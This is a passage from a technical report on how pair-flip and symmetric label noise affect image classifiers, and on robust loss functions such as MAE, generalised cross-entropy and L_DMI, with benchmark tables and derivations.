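These results suggest that, after full memorisation, test accuracy is roughly (1−ε) times the accuracy with clean labels. This is what we would expect from a network that gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. If the network's accuracy with clean labels is a, the most similar image belongs to the right class with probability a and carries its correct label with probability 1−ε. The expected accuracy is therefore a(1−ε), plus a small amount from wrong labels that happen to correct wrong matches. The flip pattern doesn't enter the calculation, so the rule predicts the same accuracy for pair flips and symmetric noise. When only some classes lose labels, ε has to be the overall noise rate.

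The next table compares the rule's predictions with the measured accuracy of Pleiss and colleagues' ResNet-32. With uncorrupted labels, the network's accuracy was 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and 67.0% on CIFAR-100. The predictions were calculated for this report, and the measured accuracies are 100% minus the published errors.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Rule | Full cycle | Symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
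| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 53.6% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 40.2% | 38.2% | 37.5% |

For the full cycle, the rule's predictions are within three points of the measured accuracy in every case, slightly too low on CIFAR-10 and slightly too high on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy also differs by only about a point between the two noise patterns, although the ideal learner would find 40% symmetric noise far easier than a 40% full cycle. At higher rates of symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the rule's predictions become too high. At 80% noise, it predicts 13.4% accuracy, but the network scored 8.2%.

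More recent results come from *ε-Softmax* (2025), which lists the last-epoch accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy training at several noise rates. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reprints the same baselines and spells out the flips. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 with a clean accuracy of 70.8% gave these results under the superclass cycle and symmetric noise:

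| Noise rate | Rule | Superclass cycle | Symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 63.7% | 65.1% | not tested |
| 20% | 56.6% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| 30% | 49.6% | 50.0% | not tested |
| 40% | 42.5% | 41.2% | 39.3% |

For the superclass cycle, the rule is within two points of the test accuracy at every noise rate. Accuracy falls in a nearly straight line, with no sudden drop as the noise approaches 50%.

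On CIFAR-10, the same comparison uses the similar-class flip with cat and dog exchanging labels, so the overall noise rate is half the nominal rate. An eight-layer network with a clean accuracy of 90.5% scored 87.0%, 83.8%, 79.4% and 75.3% at nominal rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The rule predicts 86.0%, 81.5%, 76.9% and 72.4% from the overall rates of 5% to 20%, at most three points too low, but it would predict 54.3% from the nominal 40%. At an overall noise rate of 20%, the network scored about the same with the flip (75.3%) as with symmetric noise (75.5%). The flip looks much milder if nominal rates are compared, because the 75.3% at "40% asymmetric" is then set against 58.5% at 40% symmetric.

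The rule fails for MNIST under symmetric noise. Han and colleagues' network scored 94.1% at 20% noise and 66.1% at 50%, far above the rule's limits of 80% and 50% for even a perfect network. A small change to the imagined classifier accounts for much of the gap. Suppose it takes a majority vote among the labels of the three most similar training images, all of the right class, and breaks ties at random. For ten classes, a calculation made for this reference gives an accuracy of 92% at 20% symmetric noise and 61% at 50%, but only 57% at 45% pair flip. Under symmetric noise, the wrong labels are scattered across classes and seldom match each other, so even a small vote can correct them. At 45% pair flip, the wrong labels all match and are nearly as common as the right ones, so the vote hardly helps. A network that combines the labels of a few similar images would therefore gain much more under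 symmetric noise than under pair flip, which is the pattern in the MNIST scores.

Networks can also finish with accuracy well above the rule's on harder images. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a nine-layer network reached 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and 68.8% on CIFAR-100 with 20% pair-flip noise. With 20% symmetric noise, it reached 89.2% on CIFAR-10, where Han and colleagues' nine-layer network ended at 76.3%. A network that had memorised the noisy fifth of its labels could hardly score 90%, so its training probably stopped early or restrained memorisation in some other way. The rule describes where ordinary training ends if it goes on long enough, not the best accuracy along the way.

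Comparisons between papers can mislead because some report accuracy at the last epoch and others at the best one. *ε-Softmax* gives last-epoch scores for synthetic noise but best-epoch scores for human labels. Cross-entropy had a best-epoch accuracy of 77.7% on the "worst" human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which are wrong, and a last-epoch accuracy of 58.5% at 40% symmetric noise. The type of noise or the training set-up may explain some of that gap, but much of it probably comes from the choice of epoch.

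### What happens to individual classes

The same imagined classifier shows which classes suffer. Assume that it would be perfect with clean labels, that every class has the same number of test images, and that after memorisation it confuses classes exactly as the transition matrix T does. An image of class k then gets the prediction k with probability $T_{kk}$, and the predictions of k come from every class that flips into k. So

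$$\text{recall}_k=T_{kk},\qquad \text{precision}_k=\frac{T_{kk}}{\sum_i T_{ik}}$$

In a full cycle, class k keeps a share 1−ε of its own images and receives a share ε of the previous class's images. The denominator of precision is therefore (1−ε) + ε = 1, so precision and recall are both 1−ε for every class. At 40% noise, the classifier finds 60% of the dogs, and 60% of the images it calls dogs are dogs.

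A one-way flip lowers recall for one class and precision for the other. Suppose 40% of birds carry the label "airplane" and nothing else changes. The classifier finds 60% of the birds, so bird recall is 0.6. Everything it calls a bird is a bird, so bird precision is 1. It finds every airplane, so airplane recall is 1. For every 100 airplanes, it also calls 40 birds airplanes, so airplane precision is 100/140, or about 0.71. Overall accuracy on the ten classes is still 96%.

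The similar-class flip on CIFAR-10 combines one-way flips with a two-way flip between cat and dog. The table compares this flip at a nominal 40% with a full cycle at 20%. In both cases, the overall noise rate is 20% and the imagined classifier's overall accuracy is 80%. The values are calculated from the formulas above, not measured.

| Pattern and classes | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
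| Similar-class flip, 40%: truck, bird, deer | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Similar-class flip, 40%: automobile, airplane, horse | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Similar-class flip, 40%: cat, dog | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Similar-class flip, 40%: frog, ship | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full cycle, 20%: all classes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these two cases, because on a balanced test set it is the average of the class recalls. Someone who needs to find birds would care a great deal whether recall is 0.6 or 0.8. Someone who needs to trust the prediction "airplane" would look at precision, which overall accuracy doesn't show. A real network also makes ordinary errors, so its values would usually be lower after it memorises all the wrong labels. If it memorises only some of them, its values should be closer to those it would reach with clean training labels.

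Large classes dominate the accuracy when the test set is unbalanced, so Zhou, Ge and Wu (2021), in *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels*, recommend mean average precision. For each class, this measure ranks all the test images by the score that the network gives that class. At each image that truly belongs to the class, it takes the share of images ranked up to that point that belong to the class. The average of those shares is the class's average precision, and the mean over all classes gives small classes the same weight as large ones.

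Their example uses Clothing1M, a set of clothing images from the web in 14 categories with an unbalanced test set. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 74.93% and 74.92%, but mean average precisions of 73.25% and 75.22%. The first model did better on the large categories and worse on the small ones. The second model was their own, so the metric they recommend favours their method, but their argument about unbalanced classes is sound. They accept that either metric will do when the test set is balanced, as it is for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neither is enough for pair flips, because both average over classes and so can't show that birds lost recall while airplanes lost precision. A table of precision and recall by class would show this, but the main accuracy comparisons above don't include one.

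### Pretrained networks

Many current classifiers start from a network that has already learned general image features. They still memorise wrong labels if training adjusts the whole network for long enough. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S on 1,000 species of plants and animals from the iNaturalist dataset, with 40% of labels changed to another species in the same broad group. The final networks had fitted all the wrong labels. On image datasets with 60% symmetric noise, removing the labels that their audit flagged as wrong and retraining raised test accuracy by 28 to 47 points, so memorisation had lowered these pretrained networks' accuracy by at least that much.

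Accuracy falls much less when training adjusts only a small part of the network. In a linear probe, the pretrained features stay fixed and only a final linear layer learns, which leaves little room for memorising single images. *LiLAW* (2025) tested a linear probe on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. Top-1 accuracy was about 81% with clean labels and fell by 4 or 5 points at 40% noise and 6 or 7 at 50%. Under the (1−ε) rule, it would have fallen by 32 and 40 points.

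*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) first trained networks for 100 epochs on images without labels, using two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and then trained them on noisy labels. Clean test accuracy was higher than with ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the gap grew with the noise rate.

Limiting memorisation doesn't protect a network from systematic errors, however. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested CoOp, which adapts a pretrained image-and-text model by learning a short text prompt. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, CoOp kept about 80% accuracy at 80% symmetric noise, well above the rule's maximum of 20%, but scored 10.5% at 80% pair flip. This resembles the ideal learner, which ignores scattered errors but follows systematic ones once they outnumber the correct labels. Two of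 the six remedies in the same comparison still scored about 80% at 80% pair flip. Presumably they relied on links between class names and images that the model had learned in pretraining.

An experiment on text rather than images hints that, below the 50% limit, pair flips reduce a pretrained network's accuracy more than symmetric noise does when training is short. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a pretrained text classifier for four epochs on 2,818 examples. Its accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels. Symmetric noise lowered this by 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. Moving 20% of the labels to the most easily confused option lowered it by 7.4 points, closer to the drop from 40% symmetric noise than from 20%. All of these losses are far smaller than the rule predicts, so the classifier had probably memorised little.

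This evidence is weak because each kind of noise was run only once. Khan and Misri also point out that two things changed at once: the wrong labels were concentrated on one option, and that option was similar to the right one. A run with a random partner would have separated the two effects. The image benchmark above found the opposite result. Its nine-layer network did slightly better at 20% pair flip than at 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, and five points better on CIFAR-100. At 20%, both patterns are far from their tipping points, and details of the training may matter more than the noise pattern.

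### The same loss, but harder to recover

After full memorisation, the two patterns lower accuracy by about the same amount, but remedies recover much less of it under a pair flip. In Pleiss and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, the best remedy reduced the error to 12.5% under symmetric noise and to 16.0% under the full cycle. Of the eight remedies they tested on both patterns, five still had errors above 34% under the full cycle, compared with one under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, the best error was 38.7% under symmetric noise and 55.6% under the full cycle. The symmetric result was as good as training on the correct labels alone. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, however, the best errors were nearly equal, at 9.8% and 10.3%.

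The first stage of training helps to explain the difference. Suppose a network has learned the general pattern at 40% noise and memorised nothing. On a clear dog with the right label, its loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, under either pattern. If the label is wrong, the loss depends on how probable that label is:

- Under the full cycle, dogs carry the label "frog" 40% of the time, so the loss on a dog labelled "frog" is −ln 0.4, or 0.92.
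- Under symmetric noise over ten classes, each wrong label has a probability of only 0.4/9, so the loss is 3.11.

In these calculations for an idealised network, a wrong label stands out clearly under symmetric noise but only slightly under a pair flip. At 45% pair flip, the loss is 0.60 for a right label and 0.80 for a wrong one, so small differences between images can hide which labels are wrong. Pleiss and colleagues make the same point about their own method. At 40% noise, they expect the network to assign about 60% confidence to "bird" and 40% to the partner class for every bird image, which narrows the difference between right and wrong labels.

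Even after memorisation, the network may keep much of what it learned in the first stage. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained on clean and randomly corrupted labels from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by checking whether test images that are close together in one network's internal features are also close in another's. In large networks with moderate noise, the hidden features were almost as informative as those learned from clean labels. Most of the damage appeared in the last layer, which turns the features into class scores.

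Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the training images. After their pretrained networks had fitted the wrong labels, the final features and output probabilities separated wrong labels from right ones poorly, but a score computed from the network's last four blocks still separated them well. The score also worked for 40% partner-class flips on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Memorisation therefore seems to change the end of the network most, while the earlier layers keep information about the true classes that a remedy can use.

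## Loss functions that resist wrong labels

Cross-entropy encourages memorisation because it is largest on labels to which the network assigns low probability, and late in training many of those labels are wrong. A robust loss function reduces their influence. This is the simplest kind of remedy because the data, network and training procedure can stay the same while only the loss formula changes.

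### The symmetry condition

Let $u_k$ be the probability that the network gives to class k, and $L(u,k)$ the loss when the label is k. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all c possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the network's output:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{c}L(u,k)=C$$

Mean absolute error meets this condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Because the probabilities sum to one, the loss simplifies to $L(u,k)=2-2u_k$, and its sum over all c labels is always 2c−2. Cross-entropy fails the condition because its sum over ten labels is about 23 when the network gives every class the same probability, and grows without limit as any one probability approaches zero.

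The constant sum is useful under symmetric noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. The average loss over those classes is (C−L)/(c−1), where L is the loss for the true label. The expected loss with noisy labels is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon\,\frac{C-L}{c-1}=\frac{\varepsilon C}{c-1}+\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon c}{c-1}\right)L$$

The first term is a constant, and the factor in front of L is positive as long as ε is below (c−1)/c. In that case, any network that minimises the clean loss also minimises the noisy loss.

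Under a pair flip, all the wrong labels of a class fall on one partner class, so the sum over all labels never appears. The theorem that Ghosh and colleagues proved for class-dependent noise needs three further assumptions:

- No single value of the loss is larger than C/(c−1).
- The best network has an expected loss of zero on clean labels.
- Clean labels dominate, which for the full cycle means ε < 0.5.

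Under these assumptions, a network that minimises the noisy loss also has zero loss on clean labels. Mean absolute error satisfies the first assumption exactly, since its largest value and C/(c−1) are both 2. The second assumption is harder to meet because it rules out ambiguous images. Ghosh and colleagues call it restrictive but found good robustness in experiments where it might not hold. Those experiments used random class-dependent matrices, not pair flips. On MNIST, a small network scored 97.1% with mean absolute error and 57.8% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 61.4% and 49.0%. Mean squared error, which is bounded but not symmetric, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, at 62.5%, so symmetry can't be the only property that matters.

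### The proof for a pair flip

For mean absolute error and a clear image, the pair-flip case takes only a few lines (a special case worked out here). An image of class k carries the label k with probability 1−ε and the partner label k+1 with probability ε. Its expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(2-2u_k)+\varepsilon(2-2u_{k+1})=2-2\big[(1-\varepsilon)u_k+\varepsilon u_{k+1}\big]$$

The bracket weights the true class's probability by 1−ε, the partner's by ε, and every other class's by 0. Since the probabilities sum to 1, when ε is below 0.5 the bracket is largest and the loss lowest with all the probability on the true class. At 0.5, every split between the two classes gives the same loss, and above 0.5 the loss is lowest with all the probability on the partner class.

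By the same argument, mean absolute error can fail on ambiguous images, because it puts all the probability on the most frequent label even if the noise has made that label the wrong one. At 40% noise, the most frequent label for the blurred deer from the discussion of the 50% limit is "dog". Cross-entropy would give "dog" a probability of 0.46, while mean absolute error would give it a probability of 1.

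In *Robust Loss Functions for Machine Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, Toner (2025) reached the more general negative conclusion that noise-tolerant losses are rare and that none exist for most noise models. Ghosh and colleagues' result for class-dependent noise is compatible with this because it assumes that the clean loss can reach zero.

### Where the advantage comes from

On clear images below the limit, cross-entropy already ranks the true class first. To see what a robust loss adds, it helps to compare cross-entropy and mean absolute error with a loss that lies between them. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed

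$$L_q(u,k)=\frac{1-u_k^{\,q}}{q}$$

with an exponent q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1−u_k, which is half the mean absolute error. They used q = 0.7 in most experiments.

The pull of a label is how strongly one training image pushes up its label's score, measured by the absolute value of the derivative of the loss with respect to that score. If the label has probability u, the pull is 1−u for cross-entropy, $u^q(1-u)$ for generalised cross-entropy and u(1−u) for mean absolute error, after halving that loss to match the others.

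For a clear image under the full cycle, the table gives the probability of the true class that minimizes each expected loss, and the pull that a wrong label still has at that point. The values are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| ε | Cross-entropy: true class | Wrong label's pull | Generalised, q = 0.7: true class | Wrong label's pull | Mean absolute error: true class | Wrong label's pull |
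| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |

The prediction that minimises each of the three losses ranks the true class first at every noise rate, so an ideal learner would be equally accurate with any of them. Any accuracy a robust loss gains on clear images must therefore come from resisting memorisation, which is driven by the pull that wrong labels still have at the minimum. Generalised cross-entropy removes almost all of this pull at 20% pair-flip noise, but less than half of it at 45%. Symmetric noise is much easier to suppress. At 50% symmetric noise over ten classes, the same loss gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and cuts a wrong label's pull from 0.94 to less than 0.01.

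### Why mean absolute error trains slowly

Networks have trouble reaching the minimum of mean absolute error, even though the loss looks ideal by this measure. At the start of training, a network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. The pull of a label is then 0.9 under cross-entropy and 0.09 under mean absolute error. With 100 classes, the pulls are 0.99 and 0.0099, a hundredfold difference. A new network needs the extra weight that cross-entropy gives to images the network gets wrong, and mean absolute error lacks this weighting.

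Mean absolute error can greatly slow learning even when the labels are clean. Zhang and Sabuncu used it to train a ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 labels for 2,000 epochs, and the best test accuracy was 38.3%. With cross-entropy, the same network reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

Pair-flip noise slows training further. Suppose that a network has narrowed its dog images down to "dog" or "frog", with probabilities u and 1−u. Under mean absolute error, a correct label pushes u up with strength u(1−u), and a wrong label pushes it down with exactly the same strength. The average push is

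$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,u(1-u)$$

The factor 1−2ε is 0.6 at 20% noise, 0.2 at 40% and 0.1 at 45%. At 45%, the pushes from 90 of every 100 dogs cancel, leaving a tenth of the progress that clean labels would give. At 50%, nothing is left. Cross-entropy's average push from an even split shrinks in the same way, but it only has to move u from 0.50 to 0.55, while mean absolute error has to move it all the way to 1. (This derivation, too, is not from a paper.)

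The formula also implies that a confident early mistake is hard to undo. If the network becomes nearly certain that all birds are airplanes, u is close to zero, and the correct bird labels have almost no effect.

Mean absolute error has also performed poorly in experiments. Zhang and Sabuncu applied the similar-class flip to CIFAR-10, with cat and dog exchanging labels. At a nominal noise rate of 40%, which makes a fifth of all labels wrong, a ResNet-34 scored 45.5% with mean absolute error and 80.1% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, they moved some labels from each class to the next. Mean absolute error scored 13.4% at 10% noise and 8.2% at 40%.

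### Generalised and symmetric cross-entropy

Generalised cross-entropy trades some of this robustness for faster learning. Zhang and Sabuncu also tested a truncated version, whose loss is flat when the label's probability is at or below 0.5, so those images don't affect training. In theory, that threshold suits a pair flip, because a network that has learned the general pattern gives correct labels a probability of 1−ε, which is above 0.5, and wrong labels ε, which is below it. They started truncation only after 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100, to avoid discarding most of the data early on.

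These CIFAR-100 results are averaged over five runs, with some images in every class mislabelled as the next class. Each accuracy comes from the epoch that scored best on held-out noisy labels, so memorising wrong labels late in training lowers the accuracy of cross-entropy less than it would at the last epoch.

| Noise rate | Cross-entropy | Generalised | Truncated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 66.5% | 68.4% | 68.9% |
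| 20% | 59.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 30% | 51.4% | 61.5% | 61.9% |
| 40% | 42.7% | 47.2% | 47.7% |

Generalised cross-entropy improves accuracy by about 10 points at 30% pair-flip noise but only 4.5 at 40%, compared with 13.6 at 40% symmetric noise. These gains are roughly consistent with the calculated pulls. The labels at 40% pair-flip noise still contained much more usable information than generalised cross-entropy extracted, since forward correction, which is given the flip probabilities, scored 70.8% in the same test.

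On CIFAR-10, with labels flipped to similar classes at a nominal noise rate of 40%, plain generalised cross-entropy reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for cross-entropy. Truncation raised it to 82.3%. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network becomes confident in some of the wrong labels because the paired classes look so alike.

Symmetric cross-entropy has a different motivation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, noticed that cross-entropy underfits some classes while it overfits others. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the accuracy of an eight-layer network was above 90% on its easiest class but only about 60% on its hardest. They wanted an extra term that would help the hard classes without adding to the memorisation, and obtained one by exchanging the roles of the label and the prediction in cross-entropy:

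$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,L_{\text{RCE}},\qquad L_{\text{RCE}}=-\sum_k u_k\log y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the label and 0 otherwise. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, symmetric cross-entropy replaces it with a negative constant A, such as −4. If the network gives the label probability u, the reverse term reduces to −A(1−u), which is mean absolute error multiplied by a constant. Symmetric cross-entropy is therefore a weighted sum of cross-entropy and mean absolute error. The reverse term pushes the network toward the label most strongly when u is 0.5, so it speeds up learning on images the network is undecided about. In the paper's experiment, symmetric cross-entropy narrowed the range of class accuracies to 75–95%.

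Only the reverse cross-entropy term is noise-tolerant, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the ordinary cross-entropy term still pulls predictions towards every wrong label. With both weights at 1 and A = −4, the loss at 45% pair flip is lowest when the true class gets a probability of 0.64 (calculated here), close to the 0.66 for generalised cross-entropy.

### Active and passive losses

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, found a way to make any loss symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all possible labels:

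$$L_{\text{norm}}(u,k)=\frac{L(u,k)}{\sum_{j}L(u,j)}$$

The normalised values always add up to 1 across the classes. Normalisation only changes mean absolute error by a constant factor, but it turns cross-entropy into a new loss, normalised cross-entropy, which satisfies the theorem for symmetric noise.

The guarantee is weaker for pair flips than it looks, because normalised cross-entropy doesn't meet the condition it depends on. Ma and colleagues extend the guarantee to class-dependent noise provided that no loss value exceeds 1/(c−1), where c is the number of classes, and say that typical losses satisfy this easily. With ten classes the bound is 0.11, but normalised cross-entropy is 0.19 when a label has probability 0.01 and the other classes share the rest equally.

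For a clear image at 45% pair flip, putting all the probability on the true class gives an expected normalised cross-entropy of 0.05. The network can lower this loss by splitting the probability between the true class and its partner and pushing the probabilities of the other eight classes towards zero. The denominator then grows without limit, so the loss approaches zero for any fixed split, even one that favours the partner.

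Normalised cross-entropy also learns poorly in practice. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, Ma and colleagues found it less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy, despite its robustness. Their solution was to combine two robust losses of different kinds:

$$L_{\text{APL}}=\alpha\,L_{\text{active}}+\beta\,L_{\text{passive}}$$

An active loss only raises the probability of the label, as cross-entropy and its normalised form do. A passive loss also explicitly lowers the probability of at least one other class, as mean absolute error and reverse cross-entropy do. The distinction depends partly on notation, because the short form of mean absolute error, 2−2u, contains only the label's probability, u. Under pair flips, adding reverse cross-entropy to normalised cross-entropy, with any positive weights, still moves the lowest expected loss back to full probability on the true class.

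### Asymmetric losses

Zhou and colleagues replaced the symmetry condition with a looser one for datasets where clean labels dominate. Suppose an image carries each label $k$ with probability $w_k$, and one label is more likely than any other. Their condition requires the expected loss to be lowest when the network puts all its probability on that label. They call such losses asymmetric, which again describes the loss, not the noise. Every symmetric loss meets this condition, and so do some convex losses, which should be easier to train with.

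The asymmetry ratio r measures how far a loss meets the condition. When probability moves from another label to the most frequent one, the loss for the most frequent label falls and the loss for the other label rises. The ratio r is the smallest possible value of that fall divided by that rise. The loss tolerates the noise if r times the ratio of the highest label frequency to the second highest is at least 1. Mean absolute error has r = 1, and generalised cross-entropy with q below 1 has r = 0.

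They modified three existing losses to obtain a ratio that the user can adjust through a constant a:

| Loss | Formula for a label with probability u | Ratio r for the convex version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric generalised cross-entropy | $[(a+1)^q-(a+u)^q]/q$ | $(a/(a+1))^{1-q}$ |
| Asymmetric unhinged loss | $[(a-u)^p-(a-1)^p]/p$ | $((a-1)/a)^{p-1}$ |
| Asymmetric exponential loss | $e^{-u/a}$ | $e^{-1/a}$ |

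For a clear image under a pair flip, the label frequencies are 1−ε and ε, so r must be at least ε/(1−ε). This minimum is 0.25 at 20% noise, 0.67 at 40% and 0.82 at 45%. For asymmetric generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.5, a must then be at least 0.07, 0.8 and 2.0 respectively (calculated from the paper's formula). As a increases, the loss curve approaches the straight line of mean absolute error. These convex losses must therefore become more like mean absolute error, which trains slowly, as the noise approaches 50%.

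The next table compares the main losses in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with asymmetric noise. The CIFAR-10 noise appears to be the similar-class flip, because cross-entropy's 74.7% accuracy at a nominal noise rate of 40% fits the (1−ε) rule only if about a fifth of the labels are wrong. The CIFAR-100 scores fit a cycle that affects every class.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
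| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 83.3% | 74.7% | 58.1% | 40.2% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 85.9% | 74.3% | 59.4% | 40.9% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.2% | 75.2% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 72.5% | 65.7% | 25.8% | 20.6% |
| Normalised + reverse cross-entropy | 88.5% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 41.7% |
| Asymmetric generalised cross-entropy | 86.7% | 60.9% | not listed | not listed |
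| Normalised + asymmetric generalised | 88.5% | 80.0% | 63.7% | 43.8% |

On CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise, the best loss in the table beats cross-entropy by 3.6 points, whereas the same loss beat it by 19.6 points with 40% symmetric noise. Several methods differ by less than a point at the higher noise rate, so the choice among them matters much less than the noise pattern.

When used alone on CIFAR-10, the asymmetric losses collapse as the noise rate rises from 30% to 40%. Accuracy falls from 84.9% to 56.3% with the unhinged version and from 82.4% to 58.8% with the exponential version. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to underfitting and say they did little tuning. Accuracy would also drop by about 24 to 29 points if the network stopped predicting two or three classes entirely, such as by calling every bird an airplane. A network trained with a loss close to mean absolute error could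 easily get stuck in that state, but only recall by class would confirm it. Adding normalised cross-entropy prevented the collapse. On WebVision's real web images, asymmetric generalised cross-entropy did better alone (69.4%) than in combination (67.1%).

### The determinant-based loss

All the losses above judge one image at a time. *L_DMI* (2019) introduced a loss that judges the relation between predictions and labels over many images together. It builds a square matrix Q with one row and one column per class. The entry $Q_{ij}$ averages the network's probability for class i over the images labelled j, counting all other images as zero. The loss is

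$$L_{\text{DMI}}=-\ln|\det Q|$$

The determinant is zero if the network's average output is the same for every label, and it is larger when different labels go with clearly different outputs. Class-dependent noise multiplies Q by the transition matrix T. Since the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants,

$$L_{\text{DMI}}^{\text{noisy}}=L_{\text{DMI}}^{\text{clean}}-\ln|\det T|$$

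The last term doesn't depend on the network, so the same network is best by this measure whether the labels are clean or noisy. The argument doesn't require knowing T or assuming that images are unambiguous. It is consistent with Bakshi and Maity's negative result, because the network with the largest determinant isn't necessarily the most accurate.

*L_DMI* describes the guarantee as independent of the pattern and amount of noise, but it fails when det T is zero. For a full cycle over ten classes, det T is $(1-\varepsilon)^{10}-\varepsilon^{10}$, which is zero at exactly 50% noise. The absolute determinant also stays the same if the network swaps the names of two classes, so the correct names must come from elsewhere. In practice, L_DMI fine-tunes a network that has already learned them through cross-entropy training.

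In the 2020 comparison by Pleiss and colleagues, L_DMI had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 with 40% full-cycle noise, at 16.0% (standard deviation 2.1 points over repeated runs). The next best method, which filters the data by cross-validation, had an error of 20.2%. Unusually, L_DMI did better with the full cycle than with 40% symmetric noise, where its error was 20.4%. The determinant of T is about 0.006 for that full cycle and 0.005 for the symmetric noise, so the two patterns weaken the signal in Q almost equally. Losses computed separately for each image do much worse with the full cycle than with symmetric noise.

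On CIFAR-100, training with L_DMI diverged at every noise rate under both patterns. The small size of the determinant is a likely cause. For a perfect classifier with clean, balanced labels, it is $10^{-10}$ with ten classes, but with 100 classes it is $10^{-200}$, which is far below the smallest positive number single-precision arithmetic can represent. A typical training batch also holds only one or two images per class, too few to estimate a matrix with 10,000 entries.

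### Losses from 2025 and 2026

Several recent losses refine the active-passive idea. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) replaces the passive part with a normalised loss built from the classes other than the labelled one. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives both parts from a single measure of the difference between two distributions, so choosing the active part determines the passive one.

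The drainage loss of Taha and colleagues gives the network a way to avoid choosing. They add one extra output, the drainage node, which can take probability that no class deserves. If the label has probability $u_t$, the drainage node $u_d$ and all other classes together $u_J$, the loss is

$$L=\ln\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{u_d+u_J}{u_t}+\beta\,\frac{u_J}{u_d}\right)$$

The last term penalizes the network less for assigning doubtful probability to the drainage node than to a wrong class. At test time, the network ignores the node and chooses among the real classes. Suppose 45% of bird labels are flipped to "airplane". With α = β = 1, the paper's setting for CIFAR-10, the ideal output for a clear image of a bird is 0.40 for "bird", 0.27 for "airplane" and 0.33 for drainage (calculated for this report). When the drainage node is ignored, "bird" has 0.60 of the remaining probability, slightly more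 than the 0.55 it would have with cross-entropy.

Taha and colleagues tested noise rates from 20% to 45%. On CIFAR-10 they flipped labels between similar classes, including cat to dog but not dog to cat, and on CIFAR-100 they flipped labels in a cycle within each superclass. They report accuracy gains of up to 9% over earlier losses at high noise, though that figure also covers image-dependent noise. They also found that cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy overfit less with an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights. Older comparisons without this penalty may therefore exaggerate the differences between losses.

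Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, make a loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all labels instead of dividing by the sum. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives the multi-class unhinged loss, which uses the scores $h_k$ before the softmax:

$$L(h,k)=-h_k+\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}h_j$$

They proved that, apart from constants, this is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never rises when the label's score rises. That helps to explain why networks are so hard to train with symmetric losses built on probabilities. The gradient on the label's score always has size 1−1/c, so it doesn't shrink when the network is unsure or mistaken. However, the loss can fall without limit as the scores grow, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues blend it with mean absolute error in two new losses.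 In tests that included flips between similar classes, they found these competitive with earlier robust losses but not clearly superior.

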